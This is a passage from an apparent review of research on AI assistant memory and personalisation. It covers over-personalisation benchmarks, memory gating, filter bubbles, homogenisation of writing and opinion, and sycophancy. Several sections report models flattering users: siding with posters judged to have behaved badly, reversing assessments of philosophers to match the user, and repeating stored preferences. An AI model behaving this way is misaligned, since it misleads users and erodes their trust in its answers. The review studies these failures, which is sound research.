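The similarity search described at the start helps only to filter out irrelevant preferences. Repetition is particularly hard to catch, because each reminder may be reasonable on its own and only the series is annoying. Withdrawal is awkward for privacy, because a system that keeps no record of what the user deleted can't tell when it is inferring the same thing again. Deletion may also do less than users expect. The Columbia Journalism Review reports research in which users had less control over what chatbots store than the companies had promised.

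To handle outdated preferences, Jiang and colleagues separate lasting interests from short-term ones, such as those tied to a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation. They require only three explicit acts as evidence of a short-term interest, compared with 20 for a lasting one.

The data only partly suit this purpose. Each history covers 30 days, which is long enough to see an interest in a holiday come and go, but too short to see someone give up a diet after ten years. Each "user" is also a composite of about ten people with similar interests, and a language model filled in the personality.

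Jiang and colleagues suggest there may be an "over-personalization tax", meaning that models which get better at using personal context also overuse it more. Their results are mixed, since adding a memory module increased over-personalisation in some models and reduced it in others.

### Measuring irrelevant use

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test questions built around the long conversation histories of 20 speakers. The conversations come from LoCoMo, an earlier dataset in which language models played two people chatting and human annotators edited the results. The team cast one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. A language model extracted each user's profile and interests and wrote the questions, and two reviewers checked every question.

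Of these questions, 318 have nothing to do with the user's interests, and another 100 are bait that sounds related to the user but isn't about them. Another 882 test whether the assistant keeps giving similar answers to different questions on a topic the user likes, and the remaining 400 test sycophancy. A language model scored irrelevance and sycophancy. The repetition score is one minus the average similarity between answers.

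The team tested six models without memory and with each of four memory systems. One system simply searched old conversations, while the others (Mem0, MemU and MemOS) extracted or organised memories in more elaborate ways. Each model's overall score was 26% to 61% lower with memory than without it. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, and higher scores are better. The last column comes from a separate test of how well each system recalls facts about the user.

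| Memory | Unrelated questions | Bait | Variety | Overall, including sycophancy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 71.9 | 83.1 | – |
| Plain search | 77.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 54.7 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

The near-perfect scores without memory mean little, because a model can't bring up personal details it doesn't have. The differences between memory systems are more informative. MemOS recalled facts far better than plain search, but it also brought them up much more often when they weren't needed. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, since Mem0 did badly at both.

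Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated memory systems tend to over-personalise more. This holds for irrelevance but not always for repetition, since plain search gave the most repetitive answers with two of the Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so newer models may handle the same memories better.

Part of the problem starts in retrieval. When a question had nothing to do with the user's past, the memory systems should have returned nothing, but they still returned entries, most with low similarity to the question. A minimum similarity score would filter out many of these. It would do little in the bait cases, where the retrieved memories closely resembled the question (about 80% similarity on average for MemU).

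The models then gave more than twice as much attention per token to the retrieved text as to the question. Attention is the weight that a model puts on each earlier word when it writes the next one. These weights are only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but they fit the scores.

Hu and colleagues also tried existing remedies that either rerank and filter memories after retrieval or compress them. These helped only a little and often made useful personalisation worse, and the models still scored far lower than they did without memory.

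Explicitly stated preferences can intrude in the same way. In Every's *Why I Turned Off ChatGPT's Memory*, a user describes how ChatGPT applied one line from his custom instructions to interior decor, marketing plans and Python debugging. He concedes that "technically, it's doing what I asked". *PersistBench*, another set of tests from 2026, calls this cross-domain leakage.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* reports that, across 105 scenarios, stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness changed how seven leading models used software tools on tasks where the traits didn't apply. For instance, an assistant that inferred impatience from a remark about slow restaurants might set too short a time limit on a security scan. The user would probably never realise that the remark had led the scan to miss a virus.

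### The favourite novel

A stored preference can be related to a question without answering it. Researchers at the AI company Writer tested such a case, according to TechCrunch's *How memory tools can make AI models worse* (2026). They recorded that a user's favourite book was *Station Eleven*, a novel about the survivors of a pandemic, and then asked models to name a bestselling dystopian book. The stored preference made the models far more likely to name *Station Eleven*.

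The example matches a test in the workshop version of *Recalling Too Well*, one of Writer's two papers on personal context. In that test, answers matched the user's stored preference 87 to 91% of the time with memory systems, and 47 to 55% of the time when the researchers pasted the old conversation in front of the question instead.

Zep, a company whose memory product was part of the test, disputes how Writer presents these results. Zep's *Sycophancy is a design choice* reproduces more of the figures:

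| Context given to the model | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 21% |
| Old conversation | 47% | 56% |
| Zep | 57% | 58% |
| Mem0 | 87% | 87% |

The range in Writer's summary leaves out Zep, which did only slightly worse than the pasted conversation. But the pasted conversation alone more than doubled the rate for both models, so a stored favourite can affect answers where it doesn't belong even without a special memory system.

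Zep also objects that Writer's instructions told the models to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories", while the comparison with the old conversation had no such instruction. This is a serious flaw, because a model that names the favourite book may just be following the instruction. But the instruction can't explain everything, since by Zep's account its own product ran under the same kind of instruction and scored 30 points lower than Mem0.

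Zep's other objection seems weaker. Zep argues that personalisation is meant for recommending someone's favourite dystopian novel when they ask for a dystopian novel. But which books sell best doesn't depend on the user's taste, and someone looking for their next book doesn't need to be recommended one they already love. An assistant could use the preference to pick a similar novel, but it shouldn't recommend the favourite.

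In Writer's other paper, *The Price of Agreement*, which deals with finance, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a user's preferences that contradicted the correct answer, and most of the models failed. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) adds that the effect depended on how the models received the information. Placing it directly in the prompt reduced accuracy more, but models were more likely to mention the conflict. When a tool returned it, as a real memory system would, accuracy fell less, but the models hardly ever mentioned the conflict. Users have to notice an intrusive preference before they can correct it, and that is harder when the preference comes from a tool.

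### Deciding what to store

A preference that the system never stores can't affect later conversations. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) proposes deciding conversation by conversation whether to store anything. For example, one user may work on recipes for months and ask about travel once, while another is planning a honeymoon and wants a single recipe. The paper's session-level gate is designed to identify which conversations belong to a user's long-running project, and it stores nothing from the rest.

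In and colleagues tested a gate that keeps one-off conversations out of the assistant's memory, using 20 simulated users with an average of 54 conversations each over about 17 months. When the gate always classified conversations correctly, a memory of fixed size kept substantially more of what the user later needed, and the assistant did better on later tasks. The gates they could build were too inaccurate to achieve more than incremental gains. Judging whole conversations is also rather crude. If the user mentions a nut allergy in a one-off chat about a trip, even a gate that correctly labels the chat as one-off will discard the allergy.

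Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback*, decide fact by fact. Their gate estimates the probability $\eta$ that a later answer will need a fact, and stores the fact if

$$\eta \ge \frac{c_{\text{store}}}{b+c_{\text{miss}}+c_{\text{store}}}.$$

Here $b$ is the gain from storing a useful fact, $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the loss from discarding one, and $c_{\text{store}}$ is the loss from storing a useless one. The gate learns from later outcomes, counting a stored fact as useful if the assistant retrieves and uses it. It learns nothing from discarded facts, because nobody finds out whether they would have helped.

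The gate therefore starts with patterns learned from other users and then adapts to the current one. It leans towards accepting facts it is uncertain about so that it can learn about them. Ji and colleagues prove that its total loss, relative to a gate that knew the user's true pattern from the start, grows no faster than the smaller of $T\epsilon$ and $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $T$ is the number of facts, $\epsilon$ is the error in the starting estimate, and $d$ is the number of features that describe a fact. The $d\sqrt{T}$ bound means that the average loss per fact shrinks as the history grows. The proof assumes that the value of useful facts becomes apparent reasonably soon.

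Patterns from other users carry over to some extent. For these users, who were also simulated, a simple classifier trained on a user's own facts ranked a useful fact above a useless one 76% of the time, compared with 62% for one trained on the other 19 users. On longer histories, the figures were 72% and 67%. The full method outperformed both storing everything and the gates based on language models at every memory size and history length tested.

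The way the gate learns could reinforce over-personalisation. If an assistant mentions a user's diet in answers where it doesn't belong, the gate may treat each mention as evidence that the diet was worth storing. Ji and colleagues had a language model check, when preparing their data, whether each retrieved fact was needed or substantially improved the answer, but this helps only if the model judges as the user would. Storing a fact when in doubt is also a better policy for recipes than for someone's health or debts.

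Other proposals change what the system records about a preference. Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, argue for controls that preserve the source, role and scope of content when the system stores it. A note such as "inferred from three questions in March, concerns one drug" would help the system later treat the preference as a guess, let it expire and apply it only to that drug. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in the later version of *Recalling Too Well*, found that also storing the assistant's side of the conversation reduced sycophancy, because the record then includes any corrections the assistant made.

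### Deciding what to use

After retrieval, the system can still discard memories before it writes the answer. *MemChain* (2026) gives a worked example about a woman called Maya, in which the system has to name the city she visited with the friend who recommended a certain novel. It retrieves four memories:

- A friend, Priya, recommended the novel.
- Maya went to Lisbon with Priya.
- Maya went to Kyoto with her cousin.
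- Maya bought the novel at an airport.

The system first writes down that it needs evidence about the friend and then the trip. It keeps the first two memories and drops the others. A similarity search would probably rank the airport memory highly because it names the book, but the memory doesn't identify the friend or the city.

Preferences are harder to sort this way. The question about Maya has one correct answer, and a memory either helps to reach it or doesn't. If a vegetarian asks for help planning a dinner for eight friends, her diet might decide the whole menu or only one dish, and no chain of evidence can determine which. *Memory makes the difference* describes a study that sorted retrieved memories by their role in an answer. Memories that clarified what the user meant made answers more accurate and better suited to the user's constraints, while irrelevant ones led answers off topic.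 A filter that removes most memories to keep answers on topic would also lose the improvements from the clarifying ones.

### People judging their own memories

Language models did much of the scoring in these experiments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Each participant built a profile from their ChatGPT history and added recent events. They then compared pairs of answers from the same model, one written with nine retrieved memories and one without any. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories.

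| Instruction | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The first two rows are effectively ties. Using memory whenever possible did clearly worse. The researchers picked the 15 questions per person, out of about 100, where memory changed the answer most, so the percentages don't describe everyday use. But they show that a large change based on true information about someone is about as likely to displease them as to please them.

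Whether people preferred answers with memory also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%, but leaned towards the answers with memory for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.

Automatic judges were poor substitutes for the participants. A language model given the same memories picked the participant's preferred answer only 59.6% of the time, and it favoured answers produced with memory much more often than people did. A developer relying on such a judge would tend to make an assistant more personalised than its users want.

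The team then trained a reward model on the participants' choices. The model scores each pair on about a dozen features, including whether the memories were relevant and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the person, and learns how much weight to give each one. For people who were not in the training data, it predicted the preferred answer 72.8% of the time.

The team also measured how often people repeat their own choices, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. Ten participants judged some pairs again three days later. Where they had first called one answer much better, they preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time. If every such choice were equally repeatable, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 85% of the time. Both samples were small: the model's 72.8% accuracy is based on 291 clear preferences, and the 73.9% on 46 repeated judgments.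 The accuracy figure measures how well the model predicts choices, not how much better an assistant's answers would be if a developer used the model to filter them.

### Missed and intrusive preferences

Even a fairly accurate filter for deciding when a stored preference is relevant can let it into more answers where it is unwanted than where it helps, because most preferences are irrelevant to most questions. Suppose a user's diet matters for 5 of every 100 questions, and the filter is right 90% of the time for both relevant and irrelevant questions. The diet will then affect 4.5 answers where it helps and 9.5 where it doesn't, so about two thirds of its uses are unwanted. For the helpful uses to outnumber the unwanted ones, the filter would have to let the diet into less than about 5% of the unrelated answers.

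Whether a developer should accept some missed preferences in exchange for fewer wrong ones depends on how much harm each mistake does. *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* (2026), a blog post, argues for caution from personal experience. The writer turned off ChatGPT's memory because it had kept applying an outdated dietary preference for weeks. When memory worked, the only benefit was having to explain a little less. On this view, a missed preference usually means the user has to repeat something once, while a wrong one keeps doing harm until somebody notices it.

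That is probably right for tastes. Ji and colleagues' threshold for storing a fact can also apply to using one. If using an irrelevant preference does twice as much harm as using a relevant one does good, the assistant should use a preference only when the chance that it is relevant is more than two thirds.

The argument fails for facts whose importance the user may not recognise. A patient who asks about a new painkiller may not think to mention a heart attack from two years ago. If ignoring the heart attack would do 20 times as much harm as mentioning it unnecessarily, the assistant should take it into account whenever the chance that it matters is above about 5%. With one threshold for everything in memory, the assistant would either bring up the user's diet far too often or sometimes overlook the heart attack.

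## Narrower answers and filter bubbles

Using a preference can make an answer worse even when the preference is relevant to the question. Suppose the vegetarian who distrusts statins asks how to lower his cholesterol. Both preferences are relevant. If the assistant only suggests four vegetarian foods, every suggestion suits him, but he hears nothing about exercise or statins.

Leaving out useful options in this way is preference narrowing, and it can happen in a single answer. A filter bubble is a lasting reduction in what a person sees, caused by a system that selects content based on their past preferences. People can create an echo chamber without such a system by choosing sources, or asking questions, that confirm what they already believe.

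Researchers don't always distinguish narrower answers from filter bubbles. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a parent who likes high-protein food and asks for fresh vegetable dishes for a child. GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls, tofu stew and beef salad, which the paper classes as a "filter bubble" error. The answer is poor, but the parent could correct it with one more message.

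To tell whether a filter bubble exists, we need to know whether answers keep omitting the same options, not just how much a typical answer omits. Suppose each answer contains 44% of the options that would be useful to a user. Five answers to the same question would together cover about 94% of those options if each contained a random 44%, but only 44% if the profile always removed the same ones. The second case is closer to a filter bubble, though even then the user might hear about the missing options from a doctor or a friend.

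### Counting the missing options

Wang and colleagues used PRISK, a test suite of 3,000 manually checked questions and scenarios, to compare answers with and without a profile and memories.

To measure narrowing, the team combined 100 open-ended requests for advice with 50 varied user profiles. They pooled every option that appeared in the answers to a question, and a language model marked which of these would be useful to each user. If $A$ is the set of options useful to the user and $C$ is the set that an answer contains, then

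$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{|C\cap A|}{|A|}.$$

Suppose the pooled answers to the cholesterol question contain ten options: oats, beans, nuts, plant-sterol spread, less butter, oily fish, exercise, losing weight, stopping smoking and a statin. All except the fish are useful to the vegetarian, so $|A|=9$.

| | Unpersonalised answer | Personalised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Oats, beans, oily fish, less butter, exercise, losing weight, a statin | Oats, beans, nuts, less butter |
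| Share of the list that is useful | 6 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Useful-item recall | 6 of 9, or 67% | 4 of 9, or 44% |

Every item on the personalised list is useful, yet its recall is lower. Recall also gives every option the same weight, so omitting the spread lowers the score as much as omitting the statin. It favours long lists too, so an answer that explains two options thoroughly will score worse than one that names eight and explains none.

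Whether an option is useful is partly a matter of opinion. Six people who checked the language model's choices agreed with 84% of them on average, but individual rates ranged from 71% to 97%.

### The effect of a profile

The table shows averages over the 13 models. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Measure | No information | Profile | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
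| Useful-item recall | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The paper's headline figures for the damage (45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%) are percentage-point differences between the first and last columns. In relative terms, recall fell by about half.

Adding a profile lowered every model's recall by at least 27 points. GPT-5.4's fell the most, from 87.4% to 34.2%. Memory had less consistent effects. Memory alone barely lowered GPT-5.4-mini's recall but halved Claude Haiku 4.5's.

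The models differed much more in how often they brought in irrelevant details. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0. When asked about GDP, Claude Haiku explained it correctly, then added that a retired police officer might compare it to crime statistics. Such remarks are mostly harmless, but profiles also reduced accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by up to 4.3%.

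To test for sycophancy, Wang and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing cases in which other readers had decided that they had. Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the poster 67.5% of the time without a user profile, and adding a profile raised that by 19.5 percentage points. The team also requested assessments of philosophers for users whose profiles favoured one school of thought. When they inverted the user's preference, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

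That result is about opinions rather than lists of options, but it shows that two people could receive opposite assessments of the same philosopher. It probably overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the wider analysis started from questions that had already produced sycophantic answers.

The size of the loss in recall is also uncertain, because the paper's figures don't all agree. The main table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a recall of 30.6% with profile and memory, while a later table gives 62.5% for what appears to be the same set-up. A statistical analysis of 200 user-question pairs attributes a fall of only 5.5 points to the profile, compared with 37.8 in the main table. The text also attributes a sycophancy result to Gemini 2.5 Flash that the table lists under Gemini 2.5 Pro. The recall figures for individual models above come from the main table. Both tables and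 the statistical analysis show that personalisation reduces recall, but by widely different amounts.

### Who misses which options

Wang and colleagues compared 40 personalised answers to two of the questions, about work stress and side income, with unpersonalised ones. Of the personalised answers, 33 contained fewer options. In the most extreme case, a teenage musician got 13% as many options as the unpersonalised answer contained.

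The paper's evidence that omissions follow age, gender and health also comes from the side-income question. Users aged 22 or under were more likely to get suggestions for online surveys and small digital tasks, and less likely to get suggestions for professional work. Women got more suggestions to sell crafts or take freelance photographs, and fewer suggestions for better-paid careers. People in poor physical health got fewer suggestions for consulting and other well-paid work.

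This pattern is worrying, but it comes from one question. The team tested 42 options for each attribute at the 5% significance level, so about two options per attribute could appear to differ by chance. Some differences may also be sensible, because a 17-year-old can't easily take up a profession in the evenings. The gap for people in poor health is harder to defend, because the team's own instructions for judging usefulness give consulting as an example of work that a physically ill person could reasonably do.

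### Asking the model to reflect first

Wang and colleagues tried a simple remedy on five of the models. Before answering, each model had to reason about whether the question needed the profile and memories. The table shows scores without and with this step, with both profile and memory switched on.

| Model | Avoiding irrelevant details | Useful-item recall | Resisting sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
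| GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5 → 100 | 39.1 → 45.4 | 20.3 → 48.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 91.0 | 30.6 → 38.9 | 0.4 → 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.7 → 96.5 | 36.6 → 42.1 | 24.1 → 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1 → 85.5 | 46.9 → 53.1 | 14.9 → 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 36.3 | 0.4 → 21.0 |

Reflection removed most of the irrelevant remarks but recovered only a small part of the lost recall. Sycophancy improved more, though every model still scored well below what it had scored without personalisation.

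The paper's explanation is that a profile implicitly changes the range of answers the model considers, so suppressing explicit mentions of the user doesn't undo the effect. For narrowing, there may be a simpler reason. The reflection step checks whether personal information is needed, and it often is when someone wants advice on side income. The model can correctly decide to use the profile but then rule out too many answers because of it. A relevance gate would have the same weakness, since it doesn't limit which answers a preference can rule out once the gate lets it through.

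### Whether a shorter list is a harm

People rated the narrower answers almost as useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, average usefulness was 4.6 without personal information, 4.5 with a profile and 4.3 with both profile and memory, although recall had roughly halved. The remaining options may have been good enough, but the ratings are weak evidence that nothing was lost, because people who read a list of good ideas have no reason to notice that others are missing.

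Wang and colleagues accept that less variety can help someone who wants a tailored recommendation and hurt someone who is exploring or needs a balanced decision. That seems right. A person choosing tonight's dinner loses little if an assistant names three suitable dishes out of thirty, but the cholesterol patient may lose a lot, because the missing option could be far more effective than the ones he received.

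Narrowing can also do harm that no individual user would report. Each woman who asks about side income might be content with the suggestions she gets, while women as a group hear about better-paid work less often than men do. Only a comparison across users would reveal this.

### Ten answers to the same question

A language model wrote the memories in PRISK. For *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead extracted preferences from real conversations between people and chatbots, and mixed each conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones. They then wrote questions on a related subject in a different situation. For instance, a user who prefers Python for one kind of cloud program might ask which language to use for a quite different project. The old preference is a reasonable answer to such questions, but far from the only one.

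The team put each of 1,000 questions to six models ten times. A language model grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups,

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$. Ten identical recommendations have an entropy of 0, an even split between two gives 1 bit, and ten different ones give 3.3 bits.

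| What the model received | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|
| Full conversation history | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | −21.8% |
| Plain search of past conversations | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | −39.9% |
| Mem0 | −46.7% |

The five memory systems reduced variety by 34.1% on average. Giving models the full history made little difference on average, though it reduced variety in Claude Haiku 4.5 and increased it in some other models. So the loss probably comes more from how memory systems process a user's past than from the model's access to it. A system that condenses fifty conversations into "prefers Python" makes that preference more prominent than it was in the conversations.

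Longer histories weakened the effect. In a test on 200 of the questions, A-Mem reduced the average number of different answers, compared with using no memory, by 1.39 when the history held only the conversation containing the preference and by 0.54 when it also held 100 other conversations.

These results come closer to a filter bubble than PRISK's do. With memory, about 34% of the questions got essentially the same answer all ten times, compared with about 6% without it. So as long as the memory stays the same, the missing options often stay missing. But Tan and colleagues kept the histories fixed, so they couldn't observe whether a narrower answer leads to a narrower next conversation and then a narrower memory. They also chose questions whose answers varied without memory and could be affected by the preference, so the effect on everyday questions may well be smaller.

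### From feeds to assistants

Eli Pariser popularised the term in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Gârbacea cites the book for the worry that a system that learns which perspectives and sources a user prefers will keep confirming them. She thinks language models could make this worse than recommender systems do, because they also analyse and combine the information they find. Someone scrolling through a feed can see which newspaper a story comes from, while a summary's reader may not be able to tell what it left out. But an assistant's user needs only one sentence to ask for the opposing case.

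A filter bubble requires a feedback loop like the one described earlier for distrust of statins. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who watches a few anime clips, after which anime gradually replaces travel and science in the feed over several rounds. According to the paper, the most direct test would give real people different recommenders over many rounds, but such a study is difficult to control and repeat at scale.

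Researchers used language models to simulate 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys. They ran the simulation for 15 rounds and retrained the recommender after each. Traditional recommenders, which score each product separately, narrowed the range of products shoppers saw more than generative recommenders did, which compose a recommendation as a sequence of codes. The generative systems also drifted towards a smaller set of codes, though larger models kept more variety.

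This is hard to apply to people, because a simulated shopper had to pick one product from the list in every round and couldn't search elsewhere or leave the site. The design therefore built in much of the dependence that a filter bubble needs.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT selects information according to a user's inferred politics. They created accounts whose memory or custom instructions contained views typical of Republican or Democratic voters on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They then asked GPT-4o eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from a blank account.

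ChatGPT's advice on how to improve America followed the user's inferred politics. It recommended securing the border and cutting regulation when the custom instructions contained Republican views, and automatic voter registration and clean energy when they contained Democratic ones. The news stories it chose didn't vary with the user's politics, as they would in a filter bubble in the usual sense, and neither did its answers about scientific developments or the effects of climate change.

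The test was very small, and most questions got one answer per set-up, so chance differences are hard to exclude. The researchers also measured how many words two answers shared. Answers from the two versions of the Republican account overlapped no more (0.23) than answers from the Republican and Democratic accounts with memory (0.24), so the researchers' conclusion depends on their reading of the answers. ChatGPT also kept producing strong counter-arguments while they were trying to get Republican views on vaccination and diversity programmes into its memory, which fits poorly with the idea of an echo chamber.

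### Echo chambers that users build

People can narrow what they read even when the assistant knows nothing about them. Sharma, Liao and Xiao studied this in a 2024 experiment on conversational search, where people look for information by talking to a language model. According to Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's description of the research, searching this way can lead people to seek information that matches their views, and can increase polarisation, even when the model is meant to be neutral. Tan and colleagues add that the effect is stronger when the model reinforces the user's view. Limiting the use of inferred preferences might remove that extra effect, but it wouldn't change the questions people choose to ask.

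Many people would probably also choose an assistant that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 participants talk to assistants with different opinions and personalities. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching the assistant's personality to the participant's had little or no benefit. If people can choose between assistants with different opinions, they may sort themselves into echo chambers even if no company infers their politics.

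### Personal style with fixed facts

Personalisation can also bring people's beliefs closer to the truth. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated their belief in a political statement on a five-point scale, read three responses to it, and could then change their rating. The control group read responses from three other participants. In the treatment group, a bot wrote one of the three responses, using news sources and a style of argument that a model predicted the participant would like.

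Ratings moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it. (One of the paper's tables swaps the two groups, but the text and figures match this order.) About 70% of the treatment group chose to follow the bot at least once. The other people the treatment group followed also tended to have more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed.

The experiment doesn't show that personalisation caused the improvement, because no group had an unpersonalised bot. The researchers also told the bot whether each statement was true. A bot that simply gave the evidence might have done as well. The result does show that an assistant can adapt its sources and style without leading people away from the facts. It also suggests that less variety isn't always bad, since a group in which fewer people believe false statements has a narrower range of beliefs. Proma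 and colleagues warn that a malicious bot of the same design could spread misinformation.

### When everyone gets the same answer

Switching personalisation off can reduce variety in another way, by making different people's answers alike. The total variety of answers $Y$ across users $U$ has two parts:

$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid U)+I(Y;U).$$

$H(Y\mid U)$ measures the variety a typical user would see over many answers, and $I(Y;U)$ measures how much the answers depend on who is asking. The values below are in bits, for two equally common groups of users and two possible answers.

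| Arrangement | Variety for each user | Difference between groups | Total variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A or B at random | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One group always gets A, the other always B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone always gets A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row describes two filter bubbles, and the third describes homogenisation, in which everyone's answers converge. An individual user gets equally narrow answers in both cases, but with two filter bubbles, people can still learn about the other answer by talking to someone from the other group.

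There is some evidence that unpersonalised models make people's writing more alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Among those who had the model write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the others were with theirs.

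Gârbacea cites the rise in neutral essays as an effect of "prolonged model exposure", but each participant wrote only one essay. Participants also chose how much to use the model, so people with weaker opinions may simply have delegated more of the writing to it. The researchers classified the essays rather than the writers' beliefs.

The second experiment avoids the problem of self-selection. The researchers had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and moved in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. In one case, a grammar edit changed a writer's claim that the perks of self-driving cars don't outweigh the cons into a claim that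 the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits.

Models can shift people's opinions as well as their writing. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, describes research in which people who wrote with a biased model then gave survey answers closer to the model's view. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that a neutral model pulled strong opinions towards the middle in simulated groups. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy with one of six models. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views, and the six models had very similar effects. If this holds more widely, choosing another company's assistant may do little to keep opinions from converging.

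### Requiring a minimum range

Gârbacea concludes that neither pooled preferences nor unlimited personalisation is safe for people's understanding of the world. Her solution is a diversity constraint, under which the system satisfies the user's preferences as well as it can while keeping a minimum range of options or views. For a list $S$ with a fixed number of places, this could mean

$$\text{maximise}\quad \sum_{y\in S} r_u(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K(S)\ge m,$$

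where $r_u(y)$ is how well option $y$ fits the user, $K(S)$ is the number of different kinds of option on the list, and $m$ is the minimum.

Suppose the cholesterol answer has room for four options, and the available options are of three kinds: food, habits and medicine. The fit scores are 9 for oats, 8 for nuts, 7 for beans, 6 for less butter, 4 for exercise and 1 for a statin. All others score below 1.

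| Kinds required | Best list | Total fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oats, nuts, beans, less butter | 30 |
| 2 | Oats, nuts, beans, exercise | 28 |
| 3 | Oats, nuts, exercise, a statin | 22 |

A minimum of two kinds still leaves out the statin, so the choice of $m$ matters. So does the definition of the kinds. If the developer had counted food and habits together as "lifestyle", a minimum of two would have included the statin. Useful-item recall is 44% for all three lists, because each contains four of the nine useful options. A developer who judged the constraint by recall alone would see no benefit from it.

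The constraint suits options better than facts. Requiring two views on whether statins prevent heart attacks would guarantee a false view a place in the answer. A minimum range of views makes much more sense for a question about which party has the better tax policy. The range also has to appear within one answer or conversation, because a system that only had to vary its answers across users could meet the requirement by giving each person a single option at random.

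Gârbacea proposes the constraint by analogy with safety limits and does not test it. Tan and colleagues tested weaker measures. Instructing the assistant to give diverse answers had little effect. Making word choice more random than the standard setting brought limited gains, and more reasoning tended to reduce variety slightly. Asking the question in ten different wordings helped more, but answers with memory were still less varied than answers without it.

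None of these measures enforced a minimum range of options. A developer could have a separate program check the finished list and return it to the assistant if a required kind of option was missing. Tests would then need to track how users respond to the added options, because an assistant could satisfy the rule by ending the list with a line about statins that users ignore.

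## Sycophancy and warranted agreement

An assistant is being sycophantic if it tells a user who distrusts statins that he is right to stop taking his, even if it also lists every option, including statins. Researchers often measure sycophancy simply as agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) object in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that this counts some good answers as failures, because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. They count agreement or validation as sycophantic only when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

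### When agreement is warranted

If a user says that statins can cause muscle pain, the assistant should agree, because this is true. Disputing it to seem independent would be the opposite mistake, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues record separately as inappropriate pushback. Many claims are only partly true, though. If a user who has had a heart attack says that statins do him more harm than good because they cause muscle pain, the assistant should accept the point about pain but question the conclusion.

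Matters of taste usually need no correction, so an assistant isn't flattering users when it goes along with their liking for short answers or dislike of lentils. Agreement is harder to judge when people ask about their own work. Enjoying writing poems is a matter of taste, but a user who is sure that a publisher will want them may need correcting, and easy praise would then be sycophantic.

No body of evidence can settle a contested moral view, such as a user's claim that eating meat is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the assistant to engage respectfully with claims that rest on values or faith, without endorsing or challenging them. This rule leaves open which moral claims count as contested. One way to detect sycophancy here is to test the same model with a user who holds the opposite view. If the model endorses that view too, it is following the user rather than the arguments,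 as most answers about philosophers did in the PRISK tests.

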